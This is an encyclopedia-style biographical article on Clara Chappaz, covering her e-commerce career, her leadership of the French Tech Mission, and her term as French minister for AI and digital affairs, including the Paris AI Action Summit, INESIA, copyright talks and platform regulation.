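# Clara Chappaz: from e-commerce and La French Tech to French minister for AI and digital affairs

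## Education and e-commerce career, to 2021

Clara Chappaz (born 14 June 1989) is a French business executive turned public official. She worked in online fashion retail in Southeast Asia, London and Paris, and in late 2021 took over the French Tech Mission, the small team at the economy ministry that runs the state's programmes for start-ups. In September 2024 she joined Michel Barnier's government, becoming the first member of a French government with artificial intelligence in their job title, and the Euronews article *France appoints first AI minister amid political unrest* (Davies, 2024) introduced her as such. She left government in October 2025, became an ambassador that December, and has advised President Emmanuel Macron since late summer 2026.

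| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| From 2015 | Director at Zalora, an online fashion retailer, in Bangkok and Singapore |
| 2016 to 2018 | MBA student at Harvard; founder of Lullaby; consulting at BCG in New York |
| 2018 to early 2019 | Vice-president for international business at Lyst, London |
| February 2019 to September 2021 | Commercial director, Vestiaire Collective, Paris |
| November 2021 to September 2024 | Director of the French Tech Mission |
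| 21 September to 23 December 2024 | Secretary of state for AI and digital affairs (Barnier government) |
| 23 December 2024 to 5 October 2025 | Minister delegate for AI and digital affairs (Bayrou government) |
| December 2025 to summer 2026 | Ambassador for digital affairs and AI |
| From late summer 2026 | Adviser to President Macron on attractiveness to investors, digital affairs and AI |

The dates from February 2019 to October 2025 come from two declarations of interests that Chappaz signed in February and November 2025 for the HATVP, the authority that checks what French public officials declare. Those forms go back only five years, so the early rows are based on conference biographies. The starting dates at Zalora and as ambassador come from a weaker source, The Big Whale's profile page *Clara Chappaz*. Perreau's *Clara Chappaz* (2026) reported the latest post in Les Echos on 24 July,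 and FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026) listed it among the appointments of early September.

The posts she has held since 2024 carry very different powers. The Connexion explains that a French secretary of state, unlike the holder of the grander British title, is a member of the government who works under a more senior minister. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Secrétaire d'État dernier échelon de la hiérarchie ministérielle*, written when François Fillon was prime minister, adds that secretaries of state command no administration of their own and by custom have at most five advisers. A minister delegate ranks one step higher but still works under a senior minister. An ambassador for a policy field makes no domestic policy. Paris Blockchain Week's *Clara Chappaz* contrasts the regulation, funding and legislation she handled as a minister with the ambassador's work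 of speaking for France at the G7, the G20, the UN and the OECD. A presidential adviser sits on the president's staff and signs no decrees, so the adviser's influence depends on the president's attention.

Macron's *Décret du 21 septembre 2024 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2024) made Chappaz a secretary of state under the minister for higher education and research, and listed her last. Some profiles wrongly call her a minister delegate from that date. In *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*, Philippe Latombe, a centrist member of parliament, questioned how she could cover so wide a field from the bottom of the order of protocol. She became minister delegate three months later, when François Bayrou formed the next government, under Macron's *Décret du 23 décembre 2024 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2024), which also moved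 her to the economy ministry. Both decrees admitted her to cabinet only for business within her own remit, so the promotion mattered less there than it sounds. Each time, she waited weeks for a decree formally defining that remit. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2025-388 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025) cites the two decrees, dated 7 November 2024 and 31 January 2025.

### Business school and Southeast Asia

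Chappaz took a master's degree in business administration and management at ESSEC, a selective French business school, as part of the class of 2012. In *Clara Chappaz (E12), CEO La French Tech* (2022), an interview with the school's alumni magazine, Reflets Magazine, she remembered the student union best, because it taught her to organise events and to find out what students wanted. She also liked having to put together her own curriculum, which got her used to making decisions early.

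No source found shows her doing technical work on AI before 2024, whether as an engineer, a researcher or an employee of an AI company. The OECD's *Clara Chappaz*, a speaker biography from her time as secretary of state for AI, lists business school, e-commerce, the MBA and the French Tech Mission, but no technical work.

Her first job was in Hong Kong. *Clara Chappaz, the new Director of La French Tech*, a podcast announcement from the French venture capital firm Daphni, describes the job as a V.I.E., a placement with a French company abroad under a state-backed scheme for young people, but does not name the employer. She then moved into e-commerce, and by 2015 she was at Zalora.

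Zalora sells clothes online across Southeast Asia. When it opened in 2012, it struggled, as new shopping sites usually do, to attract fashion brands without shoppers and shoppers without brands. NTU's *How ZALORA Built an ASEAN E commerce Platform from Scratch*, which summarises a business-school case by Ivy Kwan and Linny Ng, describes how the company first sold clothes under its own label, then used the traffic to bring in Topshop and Mango. Zalora also paid for its own logistics because delivery in the region was unreliable.

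Sources disagree about Chappaz's role there. Her conference biographies give her title as "Director" and place her in Bangkok and Singapore. The Big Whale's profile describes her as director general, while Daphni describes her as a regional manager at an unnamed Asian marketplace company. Regional manager seems most likely because she was only a few years out of business school, but that is a guess, and none of these pages identifies the team or market she ran.

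A better clue to what she learned is *ZALORA*, an essay that a student named only as Clara posted on a Harvard site in November 2016. The writer is very probably Chappaz, who had just started at Harvard, and a fellow student thanked her for the "insider info". The essay explains how Zalora's buyers followed page views, clicks and conversion rates (the share of visits that end in a purchase) as they came in, and chose stock accordingly. Heavy searching for traditional dress in Malaysia and Indonesia led the company to start a label for it, Zalia, in 2015. Zalora's own fleet delivered 70% of orders and took payment in cash at the door. The essay also criticises Zalora for making outside retailers list their goods through a slow manual process, and for spending most of its advertising budget on existing customers.

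Clara (2016) commented on another student's post that month, describing a trial shop that her former employer had opened in Singapore. People who had never bought anything online could try clothes on there and learn how to order them. She said the shop brought the website up to 15% new customers a month.

### Harvard, Lullaby, BCG and Lyst

The fullest account of what she did next is Sifted's *Clara Chappaz*, a speaker biography from a news site that covers European start-ups. It dates her Harvard MBA to 2016 to 2018 and places her own company, Lullaby, in the same period. Lullaby was a marketplace where parents could buy and sell used baby products. No biography records how large it grew or how it ended. She later advised Morgan Hilmi, an ESSEC classmate and co-founder of Beebs, which runs a marketplace for young parents.

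The other was strategy consulting for the Boston Consulting Group in New York. The Women's Forum's *Clara Chappaz* presents this as an ordinary job between Zalora and Lyst. If Sifted's timing is right, it was more likely a placement during her degree.

Lyst is a London-based fashion search engine that gathers items from many online shops. The luxury group LVMH was among its backers. Chappaz was vice-president for international business, and the Women's Forum credits her with launching the site in seven countries. She graduated from Harvard in 2018 and joined a new employer in February 2019, so she probably spent well under a year at Lyst, and some of those launches may have been under way before she arrived.

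### Vestiaire Collective

Her new employer was Vestiaire Collective, a Paris company founded in 2009 that lets individuals sell used designer clothes and accessories to one another. Chappaz told Reflets Magazine that she joined because she cared about less wasteful ways of consuming, found the marketplace model intellectually challenging, and wanted to come home and work for a French company. Her interest in second-hand clothes seems to have been real and older than the job, if the Harvard student Clara was indeed Chappaz. In 2016 the student praised the French label A.P.C. for taking back worn jeans and reselling them, and called Patagonia brave for asking its customers to buy less.

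Vestiaire Collective owns none of the clothes on its site. A seller photographs an item, describes it and sets a price, and the company's staff vet the listing before it appears. When the item sells, the company keeps a share of the price as commission. Its revenue depends on the number of sales, the prices and the commission rate. A high rate earns more on each sale but puts sellers off, or makes them ask for more than buyers will pay. Sellers are scarcer than buyers in this market, as Charles Gorra, founder of the rival site Rebag, told Parisi (2019) in *Resale platform Vestiaire Collective lowered its own commission to drive up sales*.

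By early 2019 the company had about 900,000 items on sale and a reputation for charging too much. Its new chief executive, Max Bittner, who had run the Southeast Asian retailer Lazada, cut the commission from 10 April. In an example from FashionNetwork.com's *Vintage fashion resale site Vestiaire Collective reviews its sales commissions*, a shirt that used to sell for €100 would now cost €75 plus a €2.99 transaction fee, and the seller would receive €60 in both cases. The company's share fell from €40 to about €18, including the fee. The commission was now at most €15 on items under €150, and 25% on those between €151 and €2,000. (Parisi gives a flat 17% for the cheaper items, but €15 was then worth about $17, so the percent sign looks like a mistake.) Among rivals, the French site VideDressing charged nothing below €150, while The RealReal in the United States kept 60% of anything under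 $145.

Direct Shipping followed on 4 September 2019, allowing sellers to post items straight to buyers. Until then, sellers had posted every item to one of Vestiaire Collective's offices, in Paris, London, New York, Milan, Berlin or Hong Kong, where experts checked that it was genuine and in the promised condition before the company sent it on to the buyer. FashionNetwork.com, in *Fashion resale specialist Vestiaire Collective introduces option to buy directly from vendors*, put the saving at €10 per purchase.

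The obvious danger was fakes, and checking for them was what set the company apart from cheaper sites. It therefore limited the option at first to items under €200, sellers with a good record, and customers in the European Union. The company said it had found no significant risk in those cases in its own data. It presumably continued to think so, because it later raised the limit well above €200. According to the Ellen MacArthur Foundation's *Rethinking business models for a thriving fashion industry*, which describes the site as it was around 2021, most items under €1,000 were eligible, as were some more expensive ones from trusted sellers. Vestiaire Collective warns buyers on its help pages that it does not check these orders before delivery.

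Chappaz told Reflets Magazine that this was the most important project she worked on at the company. She said Direct Shipping allowed Vestiaire Collective to lower its commission, which brought in sellers, the key to the marketplace's success. This makes economic sense, because checking a €60 shirt can't cost much less than checking a €600 coat, and a €15 commission on the shirt leaves little room for that cost.

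The dates fit her claim less well. The big commission cut came five months before Direct Shipping, and Bittner claimed it as one of his first projects, both to Parisi and in the announcement reported by Ierace (2019), in *Resale site Vestiaire Collective reveals new commission structure to encourage more sellers*. In October 2019 Bittner said that sales of cheaper items had tripled since April, but Direct Shipping had existed for only one of those six months. It would be fairer to say that Direct Shipping helped the company afford a cut it had already made, and perhaps later ones. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation gives an average commission of 20%, but that average covers all prices and can't be compared with the 25% band of 2019. Her part in the project is also known only from her own account. Bittner and the co-founder Fanny Moizant spoke for the company in the press coverage of 2019.

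Chappaz held a senior role at Vestiaire Collective. The Women's Forum says she headed marketing, commercial business and international expansion, and FashionNetwork.com wrote in *Vestiaire Collective appoints Vanessa Masliah as head of marketing and branding* that Masliah would report to her. Sources disagree on Chappaz's title. Most English biographies call her chief business officer from 2019, while The Big Whale lists her as chief growth officer from January 2019 and chief business officer only from October 2020. The OECD's "Sales Director" is a machine translation from French. In her declaration to the HATVP, she gave her title as *directrice commerciale* (commercial director) for the whole period from February 2019 to September 2021. This is preferable to the other sources because she signed it. She declared net pay of €112,524 for 2019 and €170,565 for the nine months she worked there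 in 2021, and she still held shares in the company in 2025.

Alongside this job she ran an internal group, the Women Empowerment Task Force. When Reflets Magazine asked what it had changed at Vestiaire Collective, she instead gave figures for France as a whole, where she said women had founded or co-founded only 10% of businesses and received 5% of investment. She wanted women who start companies to have more training and mentoring, more help raising money, and networks where they could meet.

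The company grew quickly while she was there, from 900,000 items on sale to more than 3 million by early 2021, and from about 8 million members to 11 million. Bittner's lower prices, new investors' money and the growing popularity of second-hand clothes also contributed, and nobody has published figures that isolate her contribution. In September 2021 she left for the French Tech Mission, telling Reflets Magazine that the restructuring was done and she was ready to move on.

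## Director of the French Tech Mission, 2021 to 2024

The French Tech Mission, created in 2013, is part of the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, but its small staff works from Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, takes stakes in companies, which the Mission does not do. Bpifrance also runs many of the competitions for funding from France 2030, the state's €54 billion investment plan.

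The Mission offers companies a label and access to the administration. According to the French Tech Mission's press kit, *Promotion 2024 du programme French Tech Next40/120* (2024), each company in its best-known programme has a "start-up manager" for a year, who can call on about 60 contacts in bodies such as the tax administration, the patent office and the central bank. SAFTI, a network of estate agents, said the programme put it directly in touch with the patent office, which helped it with paperwork. The Mission also takes companies to events abroad, introduces them to large customers and proposes changes to rules that hinder them, though it can't change the rules itself. Elsewhere in France and overseas, it works through local groups of entrepreneurs called Capitals and Communities.

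Chappaz took over from Kat Borlongan, who had run the Mission since May 2018. *Kat Borlongan*, a profile by the EU's gender equality institute (EIGE), credits Borlongan's tenure with a visa for tech workers, the Next40/120 and a €25 million scheme for underprivileged founders. Much of what Chappaz ran was therefore already in place when she arrived.

In the summer of 2021 La Tribune reported that Cédric O, the secretary of state for digital affairs, had removed Borlongan because he wanted to overhaul the Mission. Officially, her three-year term had ended. Both accounts may be true, since O was free not to renew an expired term. The French Tech Journal's *La French Tech Mission's Future*, a newsletter article on the handover, repeats rumours that she had become too visible for some in the government. O had no successor ready, and the post stayed open until the autumn, when he told Les Echos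 that he had picked Chappaz from more than 50 candidates. She started in November. Her declaration to the HATVP puts her net pay for 2022, her first full year in the post, at €84,296.

### The aims of January 2022

Two months into the job, Chappaz told Reflets Magazine that the Mission was actively supporting about 200 start-ups and should reach 1,000. She stated the target inconsistently, once as 1,000 every year and once as 1,000 new companies over three years. The idea came from O, who called it "massification", and she said she fully agreed with it.

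No published figure shows whether the Mission reached that goal. In May 2024 its two main programmes, the Next40/120 and French Tech 2030, covered 230 different companies (120 and 125, with 15 in both). Smaller schemes add to that total, but they would have had to cover a very large number of companies to make up the difference. The Mission reached far more companies with lighter support, such as introductions to buyers and an online course, and perhaps massification came to mean this kind of support.

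She also wanted to move beyond the apps, financial services and marketplaces that La French Tech was known for. She said the state should do more for "deep tech", meaning companies built on scientific research, which often have to pay for a factory, because investors were too impatient for products that can take years to reach the market. Her main example was quantum technology, where she said American companies coveted French inventions and sometimes copied them.

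Her other concern was who gets to start a company. She said that half of French start-ups began outside Paris but received only 20% of the funding. Most founders came from the *grandes écoles*, the selective schools, including her own, that train much of the French elite. In the same interview, she said that women received 5% of investment.

### The Next40/120 and the fall in funding

The Next40/120 is a ranking that comes with a support programme. In 2024 the Mission gave half of the 120 places to companies with high revenue and half to those that had raised the most money. To enter the top 40 on revenue, a company needed sales of at least €100 million and average growth of 15% a year over three years. For the other 80 places the minimum was €10 million, but competition raised the actual threshold to €40 million, up from about €20 million the year before.

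The even split was new. A working group that included the stock exchange operator Euronext, Société Générale and the start-up association France Digitale had recommended it. Applicants also had to supply a carbon audit and their score on the state's workplace gender equality index. Companies founded before 2004 dropped out, including the shopping site Veepee. Chappaz's former employer, Vestiaire Collective, was in the top 40 that year, but places went largely by formula, so she had little room to favour it.

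The number of companies with sales above €100 million rose from 19 to 31, and the 120 together took in more than €10 billion, up 32.5% in a year, and employed 40,000 people. But these figures can't show what a year with a start-up manager adds, because the Mission had picked the companies for being large or well funded and had just raised its revenue requirement. In the French Tech Mission's *Promotion 2025 du programme French Tech Next40/120* (2025), Chappaz, by then a minister, wrote that the new group was breaking every record with combined revenue of €10 billion, a level the 2024 group had already passed.

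The share of sales that French start-ups made abroad did not rise as Chappaz expected. In January 2022 she put it at 40% and said it would reach 60% within a few years. For the Next40/120 it was 35.6% in 2023, and it was 38% in the group that the Mission presented in *Promotion 2026 du programme French Tech Next40/120* (2026). She may have been counting a different set of companies, but there is no sign of a rise towards 60%.

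The switch towards revenue came as funding was becoming scarce. Chappaz arrived at the end of a record year, and 2022 set another record, with €13.5 billion raised, according to the consultancy EY. In 2023 the total fell by 38.5%, to €8.3 billion. The Mission called this a year of "consolidation" and pointed out that France still led the European Union. KPMG's *Les performances des levées de fonds de la Tech en France* (2026), which counts differently, puts the 2025 total at €7.2 billion, up 23%. That implies less than €6 billion for 2024, her last year in the post.

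Meanwhile, the government's favourite measure of success, the number of French unicorns (private companies worth at least a billion dollars), rose from 7 in 2019 to 33 in 2024, well past Macron's target of 25 by 2025. A company keeps its last valuation until it next sells shares, so the count can keep growing even as funding becomes scarce. In June 2022, Chappaz said in The French Tech Journal's *Clara Chappaz On La French Tech's Future* that founders who could wait were probably putting off fundraising because nobody wanted to value a company at such an uncertain time. She said they were calm about it and already cutting their plans to make their cash last longer, and that some of the largest companies were considering buying competitors.

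### Green20 and French Tech 2030

Green20, which began in 2021, gave the Mission's usual help to about 20 companies working on the environment, such as makers of clean transport or recycling technology. The first group raised €500 million, and four of its members went public. Chappaz presented the second group, of 22, in June 2022. She argued that Europe could still take the lead in green technology because neither the United States nor Asia had yet done so. She also said that the 1,800 green start-ups in France would not solve the problem unless every other company changed too. A sister programme, DeepNum20, for which she wrote the foreword, gave the same help to research-based digital companies.

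French Tech 2030 was a much bigger effort. In February 2023 Macron asked for a list of about a hundred companies working on the priorities of France 2030, and the state had one by June. The French Tech Mission's *Programme French Tech 2030* (2023) required each company to have at least €5 million in combined sales, private loans and money raised, and a technology that had in most cases got beyond the laboratory. A committee chaired by Bruno Bonnell, who ran France 2030, chose 125 winners from 842 applications. Chappaz did not choose the winners, but her Mission organised their support, while a team at Bpifrance helped them apply for public money.

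The list fits the aim she had stated in 2022. Of the 125 companies, 69% had a factory or planned one, and more than a quarter had a woman as founder or head. The Mission had said it would count winners moving up into the Next40 as a mark of success. By May 2024, fifteen were somewhere in the Next40/120, including the AI company Mistral AI and the quantum computing company Pasqal. La French Tech (2025) later cited such companies in calling the programme an accelerator for champions. Their inclusion is weak evidence that the programme worked, because half of the places in the Next40/120 go to the companies that have raised the most money, and Mistral AI could qualify that way once investors backed it, even without a start-up manager.

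The broader shift to deep tech is real, though. The Next40/120 included 27 deep-tech companies in 2024 and 32 in 2026. Heim and Rappaport (2025), in *L'innovation de rupture au défi du passage à l'échelle*, put fundraising by deep-tech companies at €1.5 billion in 2019 and €4.1 billion in 2023. It is hard to say how much of this is Chappaz's doing, because the state launched its first deep-tech plan in 2019, two years before she arrived. Heim and Rappaport also wrote their study for the enterprise directorate, to which the Mission belongs, and Chappaz co-signed the foreword as minister.

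### Women, the regions and the elite schools

The Parity Pact of 2022 is the programme most clearly her own. She said that she had noticed the lack of women in start-ups during her ten years in the business and decided to act on it as director. The Mission drew up the pact with companies from the Next40/120. Those that sign promise to

- give women at least 20% of board seats by 2025 and 40% by 2028;
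- train all managers on diversity, discrimination and harassment;
- write job advertisements for men and women alike;
- have as many women as men speak for the company;
- help employees who return from parental leave.

Chappaz was most specific about the last of these, saying that companies attract and promote women, then lose them when they return from leave to find that everything has changed.

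Sixty-nine companies signed the pact at the start, and more than 700 had signed by 2024. It is voluntary, and the Mission's 2024 press kit does not report how many signatories were on course to have women in 20% of board seats. Little changed among the founders and chief executives of the Next40/120. In 2022 Chappaz counted 14 women among the co-founders of the 120 companies, and men ran all of the top 40. In 2024 the Mission counted 13 female co-founders and five female chief executives or co-chief executives, in 17 companies, and called this a slight increase on 2023. The only female co-chief executive in the top 40 was Eléonore Crespo of the software company Pigment. The pact, however, covers how companies treat their staff and fill their boards, and has no direct effect on who founds them.

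The Mission supported founders from poorer backgrounds through Tremplin, a scheme older than Chappaz's directorship that provides money, training and a mentor. In October 2024, a few days after joining the government, she introduced its new group in the French Tech Mission's *Annonces de la 4e promotion French Tech Tremplin Incubation* (2024). She wrote that the founders of the latest successful start-ups came from backgrounds that were far too similar, just like those of the decade before. That is close to an admission that the aim of diversifying founders had failed. HEC Paris, the most prestigious French business school, claimed 25 of the first 125 French Tech 2030 companies for its community, and HEC Paris (2025) counted 25 companies founded or co-founded by its graduates in that year's Next40/120. A ranking that rewards money already raised will tend to favour founders who already knew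 investors.

Progress in the regions is harder to judge, because the Mission's later press kits do not update her figure of 20% of funding. The network of local groups stayed about the same size, with 13 Capitals and just over 100 Communities when she started and 17 Capitals and 98 Communities in 2024. The Mission still listed both Tremplin and Rise, a scheme for start-ups outside Paris, among its programmes in 2024, but it listed neither by June 2026.

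### "Je choisis la French Tech"

Start-ups were getting less money from investors, so they needed customers. In June 2023 the Mission launched "Je choisis la French Tech" ("I choose La French Tech") to encourage large companies and public bodies to buy from them, with the advertising executive Maurice Lévy as its public face. The goal was to double such purchases, with a 2027 deadline for the Next40/120 companies that joined as buyers.

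The French Tech Mission's *Je choisis la French Tech deux ans après* (2025) reviews the programme's first two years. More than 600 companies had joined, 100 of them large groups, and the Mission and its partners had arranged nearly 12,000 introductions between start-ups and possible buyers. In 2024 eight groups, including EDF, Orange and the railway company SNCF, promised to spend €685 million with start-ups by mid-2026. A year later they and two newcomers, Capgemini and Sopra Steria, raised the figure to €1 billion.

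These are promises, and the review doesn't say how much the groups actually bought or how much they were buying before 2023, so it doesn't show whether purchases are on the way to doubling. Some of the billion would presumably have gone to start-ups anyway. For public bodies, which were half of the original goal, the review lists forums and a training course but no sum. The best evidence of changed habits comes from one company, Orange, which now has a fast track that has approved more than 200 start-ups as suppliers and guarantees payment within 30 days.

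### Critics and evaluations

When Chappaz took the job, The French Tech Journal reported some resentment that the start-up boom mainly benefited a few rich young men from top Paris schools. Cédric O blamed the resentment on a French tendency to jealousy and pessimism. Chappaz largely accepted the criticism, as her figures on founders and funding show.

Later criticism was mild. In TechCrunch's *La French Tech gears up to go in a new direction* (2024), Maya Noël, the head of France Digitale, welcomed "Je choisis la French Tech" and said her members had been asking for it for ten years. She wanted faster progress on exits, the sales and stock market listings through which investors get their money back. She also thought the next director might come from a strategic industry such as health or manufacturing. France Digitale is not a detached observer, however, because it helped design the Next40/120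 criteria.

No independent evaluation of the Mission seems to exist. The closest is ESSEC Business School and Compagnum's *Évaluation du soutien aux Startups Industrielles du Plan France 2030* (May 2026), which measures the effect of public money on industrial start-ups rather than the Mission's work. It compares companies that won France 2030 competitions with those that applied and lost, and finds small gains in jobs and building permits among the winners. Winners waited an average of 405 days for their first payment.

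Two of its findings do bear on the Mission's kind of work. Investment funds told the evaluators that France 2030 backing did not prove a start-up's technology was good and that they still had to do their own checks, which suggests that a state label counts for less with investors than officials hope. Founders said that a firm order from a customer helped them most in raising money, but that they needed more help finding one. So Chappaz seems to have been right about what start-ups lacked, even if the Mission had not yet supplied enough of it.

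Her three-year contract ended in September 2024. She told TechCrunch that she hadn't decided what to do next, except that it would involve technology. On 30 September, nine days into her new job as secretary of state, she announced her successor, Julie Huguet, an entrepreneur who had led the network's group in the Alps.

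## Secretary of state and minister for AI, September 2024 to October 2025

The post's title mentioned only digital affairs until Chappaz was appointed in September 2024. Global Government Forum's *France appoints first AI minister* (2024) attributes the change partly to France's push to lead the world in AI. In May 2024, Macron had called AI "an existential battle, on which our ability to create wealth will depend". France was also about to host the next international summit on AI, and a minister with AI in her title presumably helped advertise it.

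More oddly, Chappaz worked under the research minister, although her predecessor had worked under the economy minister. Latombe objected in October 2024 because he thought this would narrow what she could do. He also disliked her title because AI is only one part of digital policy, and he feared that the government would neglect the rest, above all cybersecurity. By the time the government replied five months later, Chappaz had moved to the economy ministry with a higher rank. The government praised the new arrangement in its reply but did not defend the old one.

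### What she controlled

The two decrees that defined her remit also let her use certain government departments, as HATVP noted in its later ruling, so she could call on officials even though she did not run a ministry. The second decree came ten days before the Paris summit.

In its reply to Latombe, the government said Chappaz was to support French technology companies, help businesses and public services go digital, and steer policy on AI. She also oversaw how France applied the main European digital laws, including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (which makes platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content) and NIS2 (a cybersecurity directive).

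Other ministers were responsible for much of the rest of digital policy. CFDT UFETAM (2024), a civil servants' union, pointed out that the rollout of digital networks, previously the digital minister's job, had gone to Catherine Vautrin, the minister for the territories. Vautrin also took charge of digital inclusion, meaning help for people who struggle with computers. Under Journal officiel's *Décret no 2025-25 du 8 janvier 2025 relatif aux attributions du ministre* (2025), the next territories minister kept responsibility for digital inclusion, and Chappaz worked on it alongside colleagues. Laurent Marcangeli, the civil service minister, led the introduction of AI in the administration. At a defence committee hearing on 26 March 2025, Chappaz referred a question about nuclear deterrence to the armed forces minister and said that ministries also shared responsibility for cybersecurity (Assemblée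 nationale, *Compte rendu n° 55*, 2025).

Her main legislation was a cybersecurity bill, which she presented to the cabinet on 15 October 2024. It would extend security duties from about 500 organisations to 15,000, in sectors such as water, food and waste. She had been in office for less than four weeks, so officials must have drafted most of it before she arrived, and her own work was to take it through parliament. The Senate passed it on 12 March 2025, but it was still before the National Assembly when she left.

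### The AI Action Summit

The summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, after meetings on AI safety at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Macron initiated it and used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for AI across the EU. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy and a former telecoms executive, led the preparations.

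Chappaz had a smaller part. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), the transcript of a foreign affairs committee hearing on 18 March, shows that she travelled abroad beforehand to meet researchers, entrepreneurs and ministers, and afterwards answered to parliament for the results. She had also made the French case at Davos in January, warning that the value of AI was "very concentrated in the hands of a few players" (quoted in The Innovator's *AI Action Summit Preview*, 2025).

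Participants came from more than 100 countries. The version of the final statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states as signatories, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action reports 61 states, so a few probably signed later. The signatories made non-binding commitments to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration and study AI's effects on jobs and energy use.

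At the summit, governments and companies also backed Current AI, a foundation with an initial €400 million for public-interest projects and for tools to build open models. France, the UN and the EU started a coalition to reduce AI's environmental impact, for instance by encouraging smaller models.

Chappaz told MPs that the summit had also produced a joint declaration to regulate the use of algorithms in sensitive fields. If she meant the final statement, she exaggerated, because it contains no rule on any particular use of AI.

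The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, for different reasons. The British government thought it dealt too weakly with global governance and national security, according to *Nobody wants to talk about AI safety*. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, Computer Weekly reported. *The Paris Summit*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank EPC, adds that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, the environment and a role for the UN. The published text mentions the last two but not existential risk, so that objection may have concerned a draft.

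Chappaz nevertheless called the summit "an immense success". She told the committee that Britain had done a lot of the preparatory work and that she still hoped to win it over, but she expressed no such hope for the United States.

Critics said that the organisers had pushed safety aside, and the final statement largely supports this criticism. The signatories praised the work done at Bletchley Park and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. They made no substantial new commitments. Yet the International AI Safety Report, by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had come out just before the summit. It covered dangers from fraud and deepfakes to biological attacks and loss of human control.

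In Seoul, AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. The most damaging complaint, made in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* by the London security think tank RUSI, is that the organisers left no place in the programme to check whether the companies had done so. That check would have taken little effort and needed no American signature. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* accuses the summit of "boosterism". *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the change from "safety" to "action" in the summit's name as a sign of the optimism Macron wanted to convey.

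Bouverot answered that safety remained one of the summit's five themes. She had left the possibility of AI escaping human control off the agenda, and said before the summit that there was "no evidence of that risk today". But she also said in French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks". Macron, quoted by Malay Mail (2025), thought having no rules was dangerous but also saw a risk that Europe would adopt too many.

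Chappaz went further than either of them, telling the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee that the summit had put *sécurité* at the heart of the discussion, even without "safety" in its name. The French word can mean both safety and security. She was answering a question about terrorists and organised crime, so she probably meant the misuse of AI, which would not answer the critics' point about the systems themselves.

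### INESIA

The government created INESIA, a body for AI safety, just before the summit. It brings together four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a state team of data scientists that studies online platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer INESIA.

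INESIA has no legal identity of its own. Chappaz told MPs that the government preferred to pool the strengths of existing institutes rather than pay for another body. She gave it three main tasks: to assess the safety and transparency of AI models, including for national security; to check whether they comply with the AI Act; and to help other evaluators measure how well models perform. It also represents France in the international network of AI safety institutes.

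Christelle D'Intorni, a right-wing MP, asked what resources INESIA would have and whether it would end up as a "small observatory" without influence. Chappaz listed its tasks but gave no budget or staff numbers. INESIA was quick and cheap to set up, but it relies on experts who also have other work to do for their employers. It also can't force a company to hand over a model for testing. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has that power over general-purpose models.

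### Osez l'IA

When she took office, Chappaz said she wanted to make AI "an everyday reality" for companies, Tom Travel reported. By March 2025 the state had several small schemes for this. IA Booster helped the heads of small firms find uses for AI, and informal meetings called "AI cafés" were meant to reach two million people. Chappaz led some of these meetings, including one at the Paris agricultural show. She worried that AI would widen the digital divide in France, where 13 million people already had trouble with digital tools.

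Osez l'IA, which she launched on 1 July 2025 with €200 million, was a larger attempt. The goal was for all large groups, 80% of small and medium-sized companies and half of the very smallest to be using AI by 2030. About 300 "AI ambassadors", mostly business people with experience of the technology, would encourage others in their region or industry to use it.

The ambassadors fit what she had told MPs in March about a farmer in the Ardennes whose milking robot and sensors she had seen. She thought he could show other farmers that they didn't need to invest millions to benefit. The targets are less convincing because they count companies that use AI whether or not it helps them, and many would have started using it without the plan. Chappaz left office three months after the launch, too soon for results.

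### Copyright talks

On 2 June 2025 Chappaz and the culture minister, Rachida Dati, opened talks between AI developers and rights holders in books, music, film and news. Developers need large amounts of this material to train their models. European law lets them copy works for this purpose unless the owners have opted out, but owners often can't tell whether a company has used their work or respected their opt-out.

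Chappaz (2025), in *Lancement concertation IA et culture*, her opening speech, set four topics:

- access to cultural data;
- business models and licences;
- how owners can opt out;
- fair payment.

Marc Bourreau and Maxime Boutron led the talks, supported by officials from both ministries. Chappaz also pointed to an €80 million call for cultural projects involving AI.

She told the artists that she was AI's minister, not its ambassador, and that she did not play down their fears. Six months later, Macron made her ambassador for AI. She promised the developers access to reliable and legal data, including cultural works, and said that the solution must respect both their business secrets and creators' rights. Reconciling the two is the hard part of the dispute, because rights holders want to know exactly what went into a model, which is often what a developer most wants to hide.

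In March she had put her hopes in a summary of training data that the Commission was designing under the AI Act, and in voluntary deals such as the one between Agence France-Presse and Mistral AI. A summary may give a large publisher enough information to start negotiating, but it is less useful to a single author. The talks were still going on, with no agreement reached, when she left.

### Platforms and minors

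As minister, Chappaz could put pressure on social networks but could not punish them under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission supervises the largest ones. In April 2025 she reported "SkinnyTok", a TikTok hashtag for videos that glorified extreme thinness, to the Commission and to Arcom, the French media regulator. Many of the videos reached teenage girls. By early June TikTok had blocked searches for the hashtag. Her public campaign probably sped this up, though TikTok acted without a formal ruling against it, and users can always invent another hashtag. The episode fits the view she gave the foreign affairs committee in March, that the protection of children online has to be organised at European level.

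### Her views on risk, regulation and independence

As minister, Chappaz mostly discussed dangers that already existed. At the defence committee hearing, she spoke of deepfakes that imitate politicians, forged documents at election time, algorithms that nobody can inspect, and attackers who "poison" the data used to train a model. At the foreign affairs hearing eight days earlier, she had recalled the fake video of March 2022 in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. She added that hostile groups often operate without AI, and that AI can also help detect fakes.

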